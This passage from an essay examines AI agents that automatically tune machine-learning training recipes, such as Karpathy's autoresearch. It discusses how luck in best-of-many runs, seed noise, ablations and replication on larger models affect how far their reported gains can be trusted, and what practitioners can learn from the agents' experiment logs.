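Critics said that this was mostly hyperparameter tuning, which ordinary software can do. In a Hacker News discussion started by the user simonpure, Karpathy replied that the agent can change any part of the code and can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. But he agreed that many of its changes seemed to adjust existing hyperparameters. A second round brought the time down to 1.65 hours. In a later discussion (hopechong, 2026) of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch*, Karpathy wrote that this round included new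 architecture code, after he had told the agent to look for ideas in a related project.

### The best of 100 useless changes

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect and runs each of them once. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 100 will on average be 2.5 standard deviations better than the unchanged recipe's true average. With 700 useless changes, the best will be about 3.1 standard deviations better. A team that looks only at the best result will mistake chance for a real improvement.

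The autoresearch loop compares each new score with the best one so far. If no change has any effect, the chance that the kth run is the best yet is 1/k. The baseline is the first run, so the expected number of useless changes that the agent keeps out of n is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)

Luck alone would lead an agent to keep about 4 of 100 changes or 6 of 700, so it is a poor explanation for 20 kept changes. In another run, according to Garry's List, the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments, when luck alone would have produced about 4.

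It doesn't follow that 14 of the 20 changes were real improvements. After a real improvement, later runs score better on average but the old record stays the same, so a useless change is more likely to beat it. But most edits to a well-tuned recipe probably make it worse, which makes records set by luck less likely.

A lucky best score also makes the agent reject good changes. If that score is 2.5 standard deviations of seed noise better than its recipe's average, a change that improves the average by 1 standard deviation will beat it only about 7% of the time.

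adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, reports that some gains from one of Karpathy's sessions did not replicate in the next, and quotes his comment that "these things are fragile." Running the winner again with new seeds exposes this kind of luck. It doesn't help if the agent has fitted the recipe to the quirks of one validation set over hundreds of experiments, which takes new test data to detect. Five-minute runs may also favor changes that speed up early learning but do harm later, much as optimizers can change places before the end of training.

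### What carried over to the larger model

A useless change that scored well by luck on the 12-layer model has no advantage when someone trains a 24-layer model from scratch. So the result on the larger model is much better evidence than the 20 improvements on the smaller one.

Karpathy trained the larger model five times with the new recipe and about 8% less data per parameter than before. The runs averaged a CORE score of 0.2690, above the target of 0.2565. Scores from seven runs of the previous recipe had a standard deviation of about 0.005. If the new recipe's scores vary about as much, their average is more than five standard errors above the target.

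The changes could easily have failed to carry over. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that a batch size of about 0.5 million tokens, which suited the 12-layer model, was too small for a 26-layer one.

Still, this is evidence about the 20 changes together, so several could be useless or slightly harmful without anyone noticing. The two models also share most of their code and data, so the changes may not help in other projects. And the new recipe benefited from 700 more experiments than the old one. A similar advantage once made a machine-found architecture look better than the LSTM.

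### Simple and complicated search

Autoresearch uses about the simplest search possible, since it only builds on its current best recipe. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five agents that search in other ways. All six used the language model GPT-5.4 and had 100 experiments for each of 18 machine learning tasks. The researchers repeated everything three times and measured improvement, as a share of the possible range, on test data the agents never saw.

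The most complicated agent, which explores a branching tree of ideas, averaged 0.193. Autoresearch averaged 0.192, and the other four were between 0.132 and 0.178.

Results varied a lot between rounds. On one task, autoresearch averaged 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.230. The difference between the top two agents' averages has a standard error of about 0.017, based on the spread on all 18 tasks. Those two agents are effectively tied, and the third isn't clearly worse. The researchers also built a seventh agent, which starts like autoresearch and explores more widely when it gets stuck. Its average of 0.208 is the highest, but its lead is also small enough to be due to chance.

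Zou and colleagues suggest that simple search does well when many small changes help and badly when few do. Autoresearch ranked first on the first kind of task and sixth on the second, although Zou and colleagues divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results. If they are right, an agent can greatly improve a poorly tuned recipe without understanding much about it, because so many edits would help. The final score is then weak evidence of what the agent knows, just as it is weak evidence of what a person knows when that person has plenty of computing power.

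### An agent that measures seed noise first

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built checks against luck into the process. Their agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, tuned small networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. In one problem, the spacecraft has to meet a target. In the other, it has to dock without entering a forbidden zone. Jain and Linares accept an improvement only after these checks:

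1. They run the default recipe with ten seeds to measure the noise.
2. They run the agent's best recipes again with new seeds. The average has to beat the default by at least two standard deviations, and every docking run has to be safe.
3. They undo the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones matter.

The results were as follows (lower is better, and ± gives the standard deviation across seeds):

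| | Distance from target (m) | Docking score |
|---|---|---|
| Default recipe, ten seeds | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 8.45 ± 1.55 |
| Best single run | 0.094 | 0.33 |
| Accepted recipe, ten new seeds | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |

These gains are too large to be mistaken for luck. The checks were more useful for choosing between the leading candidates. In the docking problem, the recipe behind the best single run averaged 0.61 on new seeds, while one with a wider network did better, averaging 0.38. The winning recipe changed in the other problem too.

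The third check can miss large effects. Jain and Linares judged each edit against the noise of the default recipe, 0.26 meters, and counted an effect below half of that as no signal. But the accepted recipe varies by only 0.007 meters, so undoing an edit could double the error from 0.10 to 0.20 meters and still count as no signal. In the first problem, four edits counted as no signal, but undoing all four together raised the error from 0.101 to 0.192 meters. They conclude that these edits matter only in combination, but one of them might account for most of the effect. A team that repeats this check should measure the noise again with the new recipe.

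For docking, the third check usefully showed that adding training examples and training for longer were together enough to meet the target, with everything else at its default. Most practitioners would have expected both edits to help, but may not have expected the other edits to be unnecessary. The learning rate had also seemed important until the researchers measured the noise with more seeds.

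Before each run, the agent also had to state how it expected the change to work and what result would count as failure. A team could score these forecasts the way it scores its own. Jain and Linares used the forecasts to decide when to abandon an idea.

### Testing each decision with what it depends on

Judging edits one at a time can mislead when a later edit depends on an earlier one. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new way of representing the data and a new training objective that uses it. The representation may not improve the score by itself, so an agent that keeps only improvements would discard it and never test the objective properly.

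Their agent writes down what each design decision should achieve and which other decisions it depends on. It then compares the program with and without that decision, keeping the decisions it depends on in place. If a decision only prepares for a later one, the agent checks whether it works as intended, not whether it raises the score. In one task, the agent had to force as many rotations as possible in a data structure called a splay tree. Its first idea raised the count from 48,656 to 67,008. It then built a simulator to prepare for a local search. The simulator added nothing to the count but had to pass a correctness check. The local search then raised the count to 69,847.

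On 36 programming and model-building tasks, Wang and colleagues' system averaged 0.646, compared with 0.583 for a standard agent with the same language model. It did better on 19 tasks and worse on 10, with 7 ties. If each of the 29 untied tasks were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time. One task, on which the standard agent scored almost zero, accounts for about a third of the difference in averages. The researchers report one selected result per task for their system, and this selection may have inflated its average.

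The method would be useful for human understanding even without that lead, because it leaves a record of what the agent expected before each test, and each test could have contradicted the expectation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a test doesn't identify a unique causal explanation. An edit that helps as expected may still have worked for another reason, as with batch normalization.

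### What people can learn from the logs

An agent's log contains much that papers leave out, especially failed experiments. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) published records of 1,197 experiments that teams of agents ran on three training tasks. The agents kept 45 changes. Another 592 ran properly but did not help, and the rest crashed or broke a rule. Each record includes the agent's hypothesis, a summary of the code change and the outcome.

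On one task, agents that could read the shared record found 16 improvements in 200 experiments, while agents without it found 3. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Some entries could also help people answer what-if questions. On a task with a fixed time limit, one agent found that the attention code was slow and replaced it. Later agents used the time saved to train on more data, and the score rose. A reader can predict that replacing the code would help less on a system where attention was already fast.

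Other results are just settings. For example, one of the recipes Prime Intellect lists from Claude and Codex agents includes a "u/w floor" of 0.3825. A practitioner can copy that number without knowing whether 0.3 would be worse or what to use for a larger model. Knowing only the value is the lowest grade of knowledge about a hyperparameter, even if the recipe sets a record.

Even in a long log like Karpathy's, most entries come from single runs, so small effects are unreliable. Each result also depends on the changes the agent had already kept, so a warm-up that failed in experiment 50 might have helped in experiment 500.

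A team can test whether people have learned anything by holding back a random part of the log. Practitioners first predict the results of some of the held-back experiments from the original recipe alone. Then one group studies only the final recipe, another also studies the rest of the log, and both predict the results of other held-back experiments. If only the second group improved, that would show that the log had added to their counterfactual knowledge. The team should rerun the test experiments with several seeds. It should also include some on a larger model, so that practitioners can't predict every result just by remembering which settings worked.

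If the log raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, the test needs about 150 independent predictions from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. None of the studies of agents described here tested people this way. Practitioners could also ask a language model, since current models correctly predict the direction of many changes, but they would have to know when to trust it.

### People used trial and error too

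Agents should be compared with real practitioners, who don't understand every setting either. Karpathy's notes on the records before autoresearch describe a good deal of trial and error. He had tried several datasets without success before another contributor found that ClimbMix worked. The record fell from about 2.76 hours to 2.02, a larger gain than the agent's, but the notes don't explain why ClimbMix succeeded where the others failed. Karpathy also found that changing the order of the data files could improve the results slightly, which he had not expected because the documents were already fully shuffled.

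The evidence for that human record was also weaker than the evidence for the agent's. Only four of the seven runs beat the target. The average beat it by 0.0006, about a third of the average's standard error, and would have fallen short without the best run. Karpathy published all seven scores, so readers can check this.

In the discussion hopechong opened, one commenter asked whether autoresearch was just "industrialized overfitting," and another asked why it should face a higher standard than human research. The standard should be the same, but an agent needs stricter checks to meet it, because luck usually plays a larger part in the best of 700 changes than in the best of 5.

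If tuning mostly taught practitioners which settings worked rather than why, they lose less understanding by leaving the search to an agent. The earlier evidence supports this, since more experienced practitioners tuned better but were no more likely to know that identical runs can differ. People who hand over tuning may therefore lose more practical skill than theoretical knowledge.

But people sometimes found general rules as well as individual settings. When Karpathy saw that larger models trained better with larger batches, he worked out a rule for calculating the batch size from the number of layers and added it to the code. He could then use it to predict a suitable batch size for models nobody had trained yet. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, recommends public leaderboards for comparing agents' progress with people's, but training times alone would not show which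 of them had found such rules. A team that wants to keep this kind of knowledge can ask its agent for a rule for how each important setting depends on model size, and for a prediction at a size the agent hasn't tried.
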